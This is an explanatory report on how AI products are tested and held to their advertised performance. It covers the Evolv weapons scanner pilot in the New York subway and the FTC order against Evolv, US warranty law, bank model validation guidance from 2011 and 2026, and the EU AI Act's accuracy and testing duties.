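In the summer of 2024, New York police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. Mayor Eric Adams had called the pilot a "Sputnik moment" and afterwards described it as "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. City Limits reports that police made 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. There were 118 false alarms. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* adds that the police did not disclose how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused.

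Cera and Koppelman obtained comparable figures from schools in Dorchester County, Maryland.

| | New York subway, 30 days | Dorchester County schools, seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| False alarms | 118 | 33,392 |
| Weapons found | 12 | 123 |
| False alarms per 100 scans | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 0.4% |

The subway's positive predictive value is correct only if the scanner, not an officer, found all 12 knives. In Dorchester County, staff dealt with about 270 false alarms for each weapon they found. The scanners may have been on different settings, and students probably carried more laptops than subway riders did. A school that planned its staffing around the subway's false alarm rate would have had far too few staff at the door.

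The pilot measured false alarms fairly precisely, because nearly every rider was unarmed and could therefore trigger one. The true rate was probably between 3.5% and 5.1% for the riders, stations and settings in the pilot. But the pilot provided almost no information about the scanner's sensitivity, the share of weapons it catches.

Nobody knows how many weapons the scanner missed, because finding out would have meant searching riders who had not set it off. It found 12 knives. If it caught 58% of knives, as in the stadium test, riders carried about 21 through it and it missed nine. The published figures would be the same if riders had carried only 12 and it had caught them all.

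The absence of guns is even less informative. If a share c of riders carry a gun and the scanner catches a share s of guns, the chance that it finds none in 2,749 scans is:

(1 − c × s)^2,749

| Riders carrying a gun | Scanner catches every gun | Scanner catches half | Scanner catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 87% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 25% | 100% |

If one rider in 10,000 is armed, even a perfect scanner has about a three-in-four chance of finding no guns, so finding none barely distinguishes it from a useless one. If one rider in 1,000 is armed, finding none counts more against the scanner, but people with guns had the strongest reason to refuse the search or use another entrance. The pilot therefore doesn't show that the subway was safe, as Adams's supporters could claim, or that the scanner didn't work, as critics could.

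A longer pilot would not have solved the problem. By the calculation used for New York's chatbot, a scanner must catch about 60 guns in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. If one rider in 10,000 is armed, 60 guns would take about 600,000 scans, or 18 years at the pilot's pace, and police would have to search everyone to be sure the scanner had missed none. Plain-clothes officers could instead carry unloaded guns through the scanner 60 times in a day or two. They should vary the guns, the bags and where on the body they carry them, since 60 passes with the same gun in the same pocket would test only one case. They should also use the same setting that was used to measure false alarms. Otherwise the police could report a high detection rate from one setting and a low false alarm rate from another.

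### What the FTC's order requires

The FTC filed its complaint on 26 November 2024, together with a settlement that Evolv had already signed. It alleged that Evolv had made deceptive claims about the scanner's performance, including that it detected all weapons and ignored harmless items. It also alleged that Evolv had deceptively called the stadium test independent without disclosing that the company had helped design the experiment and remove negative findings. The digital rights group EFF quotes a passage in which the FTC calls the "weapons detection" label "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanner responds only to metal.

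Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told NBC Chicago (*FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*) that the case was about past marketing and that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. The settlement let Evolv keep selling the scanner. But in its complaint the FTC gave examples of missed weapons and disputed how well the scanner worked, so marketing and efficacy are not as separate as Evolv suggested.

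The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms, which a judge approved on 5 December. Evolv may not make misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or any other important aspect of a product's performance, including its use of AI. Before making any claim on these subjects, it must have "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. The order defines this as evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate.

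Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. A school or district qualified if it had signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, unless it had:

- run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing;
- bought 15 or more scanners; or
- added and deployed more scanners over 45 days after its first deployment.

The order doesn't explain these exceptions, but presumably the FTC thought that those customers had been able to judge the scanner for themselves. That is reasonable for false alarms, which staff notice right away. But a school that ran a 30-day pilot may have learned as little about missed knives as New York did about guns. The Utica board's purchase in March 2022 also seems to have been slightly too early for the district to qualify, even though the FTC used the Utica stabbing as an example.

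No school received a refund. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC relied on, allows injunctions but not refunds. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but argued that even a right to cancel went too far, because it rewrote contracts that had no such right. Ferguson thought the right to cancel only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won by deception, but admitted that the FTC was on the "very edge" of its authority.

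Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 customers who could cancel did so. The company took this as a sign of satisfaction, and the interviews with security directors suggest that it was partly right. But the customers were also well into multi-year contracts, and leaving meant finding and paying for a replacement. For that reason, Utica kept scanners it no longer trusted. Shareholders did better than schools, as Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that Evolv agreed to pay investors who said it had misled them about the product, its testing and the company's accounts. Evolv has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

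### The duty to have evidence for a claim

The order holds one company to a duty that already applied to every US advertiser. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC has held that a seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC can therefore act against an unsupported claim without proving it false. If a company advertises a guess that its scanner catches 95% of knives, it breaks the rule even if a later test confirms the figure.

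How much evidence a seller needs depends on factors the FTC set out in a 1984 policy statement, including the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts would consider reasonable. A claim that a scanner will keep knives out of a school needs more support than a claim that an app will suggest good recipes. A seller that advertises a particular kind of proof, such as "independent tests show", must have at least that proof.

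The FTC has not set a standard test for AI products. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects that acceptable evidence will include how the seller trained and tested the model, but notes that the standards are still developing. But under the general rule, evidence from a stadium can't support a claim about schools unless the seller can show that the difference doesn't matter.

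The FTC's case against Workado concerned a similar difference. Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general-purpose text at just 53%, when tossing a coin would average 50%. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) quotes the complaint's explanation that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain text. Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. That was no defence, because whoever makes a claim must have evidence for it. The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

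States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software made a serious error by inventing information) of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general called its figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. The company paid nothing but accepted stricter requirements for its marketing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

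Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to rule out a rate above one in 100,000, by the same calculation as for the guns. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries, enough for this check, but the settlement did not establish the error rate. The hospitals still had to measure it themselves or rely on the company's claim.

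### The FTC's approach after 2024

The FTC brought the Workado case after Ferguson became its chairman in January 2025, so it was still pursuing false claims about AI under the new administration. But in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed that order from the start.

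In the Rytr case, the FTC had objected to what customers could do with the tool, not to an exaggerated claim about its performance. Evolv and Workado had allegedly misdescribed their own products, and commissioners of both parties had voted to bring the Evolv case. The FTC therefore became less willing to hold a developer responsible for how others might misuse its product, but kept the rule that sellers must be able to support their claims.

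An executive order in December 2025 directed the FTC to explain in 2026 how the federal ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. The directive mainly concerned a dispute between federal and state government, and it gave a school dissatisfied with its scanner no new remedy.

### The buyer's own remedy: implied warranties

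A school can't sue under Section 5, which only the FTC enforces, but it may have a claim under a state consumer law or for breach of warranty. Most US warranty law for goods comes from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Article 2 adds two promises about quality to a sale, even if the seller never made them, unless the contract excludes them.

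| | Merchantability | Fitness for a particular purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Which sellers | Merchants who deal in goods of that kind | Any seller |
| What the goods must do | Be fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods | Suit the buyer's particular purpose |
| What the buyer must prove about the sale | That the seller was such a merchant | That the seller had reason to know the purpose and that the buyer was relying on its skill or judgement |

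For either warranty, the buyer must also show that the goods did not meet the warranty, that this caused a loss, and that the buyer told the seller about the problem within a reasonable time.

Merchantability requires only ordinary quality. A school could argue that a scanner that misses 42% of large knives is unfit for the ordinary purpose of a weapons scanner, which is to find weapons. Evolv could reply that every scanner misses some weapons and that its scanner finds most guns. The school would then need evidence of how comparable scanners perform, but little is public.

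Fitness for a particular purpose suits the Utica complaint better, because a scanner can be good enough for a stadium and still wrong for a school. Suppose a district tells a salesperson that it needs to keep students from bringing in knives, and buys Express on the salesperson's recommendation. The seller knew the purpose, and the district relied on its advice. The claim is weaker if the district compared several scanners, hired its own security consultant and made its own choice.

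Article 2 also gives less protection to a buyer that had the chance to test. If a buyer has examined the goods as fully as it wanted, or refused the seller's demand that it do so, there is no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. Evolv has said that it "consistently encouraged customers to independently test" the technology. Encouragement may not amount to a demand, but a company that encourages testing can argue that any disappointed customer should have done it. A district that tested only for false alarms could answer that an ordinary trial would not have revealed that the scanner missed knives.

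A buyer can also rely on an express warranty, which a seller creates by stating a fact about the goods that becomes part of the bargain. "Detects all weapons" is specific enough to count, but "creates safer experiences" is probably sales talk. After the Utica stabbing, Evolv changed the slogan on its website from "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones". Each new slogan was a weaker claim and would have been harder to enforce against the company.

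### Whether software counts as goods

Article 2 covers goods, meaning things that can be moved at the time of sale, including a scanner with software inside it. If the school leases the scanner, as many of Evolv's customers in effect do, Article 2A of the code provides similar warranties.

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, applies less clearly to software sold by itself than to a scanner. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods and compared a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. But many AI systems now run on the vendor's computers, and customers only access them over the internet. Courts often treat this as a service, which Article 2 doesn't cover. The customer then has to rely on the contract and any general duty of care under state law. A hospital that subscribes to an online prediction tool may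 have weaker rights than a school that buys a scanner, even if both products fail in the same way.

When a contract combines goods and services, courts usually ask which part predominates. Under 2022 amendments to the code, which many states have adopted, some of the rules on goods can apply to the goods in a mixed contract even if services predominate. The amendments don't classify a purely online service as goods.

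### How contracts remove the warranties

Sellers can exclude both implied warranties. A written exclusion of either one must be conspicuous, which is why so many contracts print it in capital letters. If it covers merchantability, it must also use that word. Sellers can exclude fitness for a particular purpose only in writing. Selling something "as is" usually excludes both warranties.

An undated contract for leasing Express, available online, contains one set of terms from the reseller, Johnson Controls, and another from Evolv. Johnson Controls excludes every warranty, including merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. It accepts no liability for injuries or deaths and, if a court holds it liable anyway, limits what it owes to the installation charge. The lease runs for five years, and a customer that leaves early must pay 90% of the remaining fees. A school that pays $100,000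 a year and leaves after two years would owe $270,000.

Evolv's own terms in the same contract are more generous. Evolv excludes any warranty of merchantability but promises that the product will "be fit for its intended purpose", unless the order documents say otherwise. It also disclaims any promise by employees that is not in the contract, so a salesperson's assurance about knives would be hard to enforce. The promise of fitness is useful only if the parties agree on the intended purpose. The contract requires the product to match its documentation but makes that documentation confidential, so outsiders can't compare it with the advertising.

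The newer terms in Evolv's *Express Product Schedule* (2025) are narrower. Evolv warrants that the equipment will be free from material manufacturing defects and substantially match the documentation, and the customer's only remedy under that warranty is maintenance and repair. Repair is of little use to a school whose scanner works as designed but can't do what the school bought it for. The schedule describes Express as a tool "to reduce the threat of gun-related violence" and does not mention knives.

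Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, for example if they are grossly unfair or if the only remedy turns out to be worthless. A school district with its own lawyers would find it harder than a consumer to persuade a court that the terms are unfair. An injured student isn't a party to the contract, and states differ on whether someone other than the buyer can claim under a warranty. European product liability does not depend on a contract.

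### Remedies that come after the sale

Warranties and false advertising law give sellers a reason to test before they make promises, but neither requires anyone to test a scanner before a school relies on it. Both also work slowly. The stadium test found the problem with knives in October 2021. The stabbing in Utica came a year later, and the FTC's order came more than two years after that.

Someone also has to produce the evidence. The FTC could compare Evolv's advertising with the private stadium report because NCS4 had run a test, though a compromised one. The public knew about that report only because the university had released it to IPVM, apparently by mistake. In the Workado case, the FTC relied on independent testing. The Texas attorney general had no published measurement to compare with the error rate that Pieces claimed, and the two sides never agreed on the actual rate.

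Evidence of failure is especially scarce when a system misses what it is meant to detect. A school can count false alarms and complain about them, but it will usually not know that its scanner misses knives, because a knife that nobody detects or uses leaves no record. It may learn of the fault only after an attack, when compensation can't undo the harm.

A district can get around much of this by making a test a condition of the purchase. Before paying, it could have police officers carry 60 guns and 60 knives through the scanner in school bags, and count false alarms among students on ordinary mornings at the same sensitivity setting. The contract could state how many misses and false alarms the district will accept, let it cancel without charge if the scanner fails, and require a new test after each major software update. Some of this is already happening. The safety director of the school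 district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that instead of taking Evolv's word for what its scanner could do, he had law enforcement officers walk through it with "every weapon imaginable". He was satisfied with the results but said some small knives could get through on the less sensitive settings.

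## Banks: a separate team must test the model

Large US banks employ people to test their models. From 2011, supervisors expected a bank to have its models checked by people who had neither built nor used them, and to give control staff the authority to restrict a model. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with a looser text that leaves out generative AI, so any requirement to test a chatbot independently now comes mostly from the bank's own policies.

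### What the 2011 guidance covered

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, wrote the guidance. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The full text is in the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories and assumptions from fields such as statistics, economics and finance to turn data into numerical estimates.

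The definition includes the input data and the output report, so a model in this sense is closer to what AI researchers call a system than to the trained component alone. The inputs can be expert opinions, but the output must be quantitative. A program that estimates a borrower's chance of default is therefore a model, while one that drafts a letter to the borrower arguably isn't. However, a footnote adds that qualitative methods also need "a rigorous control process".

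A model can cause harm because it is wrong, or because people use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, a bank might apply a model built on data from salaried borrowers to people who run their own businesses.

### The three parts of validation

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected, given its design and business use. Validators first check that the design is sound by reading the developers' documentation, questioning their assumptions and asking whether the data represent the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If a borrower's estimated risk doubles when their income falls by $10, the model is unstable.

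Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data are still accurate, compare the results with those of other models, and record each time someone overrides the output. If loan officers often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the bank probably needs to rebuild it. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year.

The remaining part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year.

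Expected defaults = 10,000 × 2% = 200

Standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

95% range ≈ 200 ± (1.96 × 14) ≈ 173 to 227

If 260 borrowers default, chance is an unlikely explanation and the validators should look for another. The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession, so a realistic range would be wider. The bank also has to wait a year for the result, so the guidance recommends early warning measures as well, which here could include missed payments in the first few months.

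### Who is able to object

The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. They need competence, incentives and influence. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Validators have good incentives when they are separate from the developers and are paid for the quality of their reviews. Their influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers.

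In its 2011 text, the OCC judges independence by what validators do, so putting them in a separate unit isn't enough. One sign of their influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of their findings. Developers can run some of the tests if an independent party critically reviews that work and does additional work of its own.

A model's users are also unreliable critics of it, because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on sales will soon complain about a model that rejects too many applicants, but may not mention one that approves too many.

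If validators find significant faults, the bank should keep the model out of use or limit it tightly until someone fixes them. If the faults are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

### Models that vendors keep secret

Banks buy many of their models, and vendors often refuse to reveal the code. Under the 2011 guidance, banks still had to test these models, though by different methods. The bank should require the vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, supply test results and state the model's limitations. It should then check whether the vendor's data represent the bank's own customers, and keep comparing the model's outputs with the bank's actual outcomes. Validators who can't read the code can still vary the inputs and compare the outputs with another model's. The bank should also plan for the vendor going out of business.

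A hospital that applied these rules to Epic's first sepsis alarm would have asked what data Epic had trained it on, and then tested the alarm on its own patients. But the guidance applied to banks, not to their suppliers. It made some allowance for small banks, which, like small hospitals, may have little bargaining power. A small bank could manage without its own model developers, but it still had to make sure that a purchased model suited its business.

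### What changed in 2026

The supervisors began to relax the rules in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

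| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Use before validation | Only if validation is not feasible, with extra controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with extra controls |
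| Regular review | At least yearly | Depends on the model |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Bank that does not follow it | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | Faces no criticism for that alone |

Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. The revised text also keeps effective challenge, with the same emphasis on expertise, independence and standing. But it no longer spells out the board's duties or the authority of control staff to restrict a model. It states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises it. The 2011 guidance made a similar point but gave much more detail about who should report to whom.

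The new guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning credit score. A footnote excludes generative AI and agents (systems that can take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional formula for predicting defaults but not a chatbot that tells customers how to dispute a payment. A new and unpredictable technology seems to need independent testing more than an old formula does, though one argument for the exclusion is that back-testing suits numerical forecasts better than written answers. The footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls themselves, and Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that they must still address the risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment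 on banks' use of AI.

In November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) lists 16 components, including a defined purpose, human oversight, testing and independent challenge. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the principles for other models may be "instructive", but that a bank may adapt how often and how independently it tests.

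The framework sets no requirements, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

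### A complaints assistant, step by step

Suppose a bank that receives 50,000 complaints a year buys a language-model assistant to flag serious ones, such as allegations of fraud or discrimination, for specialists and to draft replies to the rest. The 2026 guidance doesn't cover the assistant, but the bank decides to follow the 2011 procedure anyway.

The product team owns the assistant and is accountable for how it performs. It writes down what the assistant is for and what it must not do, and collects the vendor's evidence. The vendor advertises 97% accuracy, and the team measures about the same in its own trial.

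The validation team then takes 2,000 past complaints that two experienced complaint handlers have classified separately, with a third settling any disagreements.

| | Serious | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 1,860 |

Accuracy = (80 + 1,860) / 2,000 = 97%

Sensitivity = 80 / 100 = 80%

The vendor's figure is correct, but the assistant misses one serious complaint in five. With only 100 serious complaints in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The validators also need to know how well the bank sorts complaints now. Without the assistant, ordinary staff miss eight of the same 100 serious complaints. The assistant would therefore misdirect 12 more serious complaints in every 2,000 complaints, or about 300 more a year.

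Because the validators can't see inside the model, they rewrite some of the complaints and run them again. They find that the model relies heavily on the word "fraud" and misses customers who write only that they don't recognise a payment. The validators also check the draft replies, much as a city would test a chatbot for business owners. The drafts are good enough for staff to edit, so the validators recommend that the bank launch the drafting feature but leave the sorting of complaints to people.

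| | Job | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | States the purpose, runs the first tests, supplies evidence | Can withdraw the assistant but can't approve it alone |
| Validation and risk control staff | Test the assistant independently and set limits on its use | Can block or restrict it |
| Internal audit | Checks that validation was done properly and that staff obey the limits | No direct veto, but reports failures to the board |
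| Senior management and board | Management runs the process and settles disputes; the board sets how much risk is acceptable | Can stop it or order changes |

If the product manager wants to launch the sorting feature anyway, risk control staff can refuse. They can grant a temporary exception, but only with further controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation. The manager can then only try to persuade senior management, which is responsible for ensuring that the challenge is effective. The board would probably never discuss a tool of this size, but it approves the policy that gives control staff their authority. The 2026 guidance does not specify who can stop a launch, so a bank that wants this arrangement has to write it into its own rules.

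Internal audit checks whether the validators finished before the launch, whether they were competent and independent, and whether complaint handlers are still doing the sorting. It does not repeat the validators' tests. Auditors who helped with the validation can't take part in judging the overall process. Some large banks divide responsibility for other kinds of risk in the same way, under OCC standards (as printed in OCC, 2023) that give separate roles to front line units, independent risk management and internal audit.

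If the vendor improves the assistant and the bank later lets it sort complaints, someone must keep reading a random sample of those it doesn't flag as serious. Otherwise the bank may not find out when a serious complaint gets a routine reply. At the miss rate in the test, 200 unflagged complaints would include about two serious ones. A bank that checked 200 a month would need several months to notice if the miss rate had doubled.

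### When the product team tests its own work

Without a validation team, the bank would have had only the vendor's figure of 97% and a trial that matched it. Many technology products go on sale after about that much checking. The office that led the development of New York's MyCity chatbot also ran it and reported its accuracy, and only outside auditors questioned the calculation.

Product teams that try to test thoroughly face practical problems too. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, who were planning how to check whether their systems worked equally well for different groups of people. They had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to examine and finding data. They also had too little contact with the people affected, and business pressures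 led them to prioritise customers over marginalised groups. A separate team would have just as much trouble finding data, but it would have less reason to skip a group to meet a launch date. The study covers only three companies and one kind of evaluation, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed an internal audit process for technology companies, drawing on audits in finance, aerospace and medical devices. The auditors first define the audit's scope and consider what harm the product might do. They then map who built it and who will be affected, collect the team's documents, and test the product. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles and work with the product team on a plan to reduce the risks. Each stage produces documents, so that someone can later trace who decided what.

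These auditors would do much of what a bank's validators do, whereas a bank's internal auditors check the validators. Internal testers of either kind can see code, data and design decisions that an outsider usually can't. But a company's principles are less definite than a stated purpose: "be fair", for example, doesn't determine how many serious complaints an assistant may miss. The proposal also relies on the company to give its auditors enough authority, and no supervisor would check that it does. The paper sets out a method but does not measure whether audited products fail less often.

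### Cost and delay

Separate validation is expensive because a bank has to pay skilled people in addition to those who build the model. According to the 2011 guidance, outside reviewers add costs and need time to learn a bank's data and systems. The OCC (2026) announcement linked the 2026 revision to a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". The case for relief is strongest for small banks, where validating a simple model every year may cost more than the model's errors.

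If the complaints assistant saves staff ten minutes per complaint, delaying its launch for a six-week validation would also lose about 960 hours of savings. Launching it immediately would send about 35 extra serious complaints to the wrong queue in the same six weeks. Whether the time saved justifies those errors depends on what happens to the 35 customers. The bank can avoid much of this conflict by launching the drafting feature first, because drafts that staff check before sending need less testing than automatic sorting and probably account for most of the time saved.

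### Box-ticking and shared interests

A validation team can also produce paperwork without changing anything. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both collapsed in accounting scandals.

A closer example is JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its Chief Investment Office. That January, the bank had approved a new model that greatly lowered the office's reported risk. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the office had pressed the model reviewers to finish quickly, which may have led them to overlook flaws. The model ran on spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum where its author had meant to use an average. The 2011 guidance was already in force and the bank had a separate review group, but the group didn't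 have enough influence to take its time.

The guidance suggests checking for box-ticking by looking for models that the bank changed or rejected because of validation. If a team has approved 200 models in a row without a significant change, its reviews are weak unless the developers are exceptionally good. The measure is imperfect because validators can demand trivial changes to look strict.

A harder problem is that validators and developers ultimately answer to the same management. Separate reporting lines and pay help when a faulty model would lose the bank money, because senior managers then want to hear about the fault. They help less when the faulty model is profitable. Suppose the complaints assistant wrongly talks customers out of refunds. The product team meets its targets, the bank saves money, and nobody in the hierarchy has a financial reason to object unless customers sue or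 a regulator finds out. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. A bank could follow the new definition carefully and still give little weight to harm that affects only its customers.

Bank examiners are a partial answer because they don't work for the bank. They have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

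Officials disagree about how much examiners can demand. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which spent 2026 excluding AI agents from their guidance. For now, an examiner can ask who tested the complaints assistant and who could have stopped it, but if the answer to both is the product team, the bank has not breached any federal guidance on models.

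## The EU AI Act and product liability: duties tied to a stated purpose

The EU's AI Act will require anyone who sells an AI system for scoring borrowers, sorting job applicants or certain other sensitive uses to test it first and tell buyers how accurate it is. These duties depend on the purpose that the provider (the Act's term for the developer) states for the system. A separate EU law lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, but a product that is safe does not count as defective just because it does its job badly.

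### How the Act defines purpose and performance

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider describes this use in the instructions, technical documentation, and advertising and sales statements. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose".

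This is close to fitness for purpose, except that the provider chooses the purpose. If a tool for screening job applicants does badly on CVs in French, the provider can state that the tool is for CVs in German, and the French results no longer count against its performance. Such limits are useful if the buyer reads them. Advertising also counts as part of the stated purpose, so a provider can't narrow the purpose in the manual while promising more in a brochure. Under this definition, Evolv's claim that its scanner detects all weapons would have been part of the scanner's purpose.

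Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, the instructions may tell recruiters to read every CV, but a busy recruiter will probably read only those at the top of the list.

Most of the testing duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement. A provider can exempt a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. But the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) never allows this exemption for a system that profiles people, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

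### What the provider must test and declare

The provider must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose. The test data must represent the people and setting the system is for. The Act also allows but doesn't require the provider to test the system in real conditions before the sale, subject to safeguards.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions. *Recital 74* adds that the level should be appropriate to the intended purpose and the state of the art. Neither text sets a minimum score or specifies a metric. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

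Before a system is sold, a conformity assessment must check whether it meets the Act's requirements. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself. It reviews its own quality management, documentation and development process, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which outside assessment bodies have a role, according to Recital 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. For medical devices and other regulated products, the assessment follows the existing rules for those products, which often involve an outside body.

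Unlike the US guidance for banks, the Act is binding, and a large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act is looser than the guidance in that it doesn't require the people who test a hiring tool to be separate from the people who built it. Its definition of testing data refers to an "independent evaluation", but that appears to mean evaluation on data the developers did not use for training, rather than evaluation by an outside tester.

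### What happens after the sale

The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. It must monitor the system as the instructions describe and pass relevant findings to the provider. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

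The Act does not require a deployer to measure accuracy on its own applicants or patients before using an AI system. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how the system affects people's rights, but this assessment is not an accuracy test. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this assessment.

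The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. It must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as illegal discrimination by a hiring tool.

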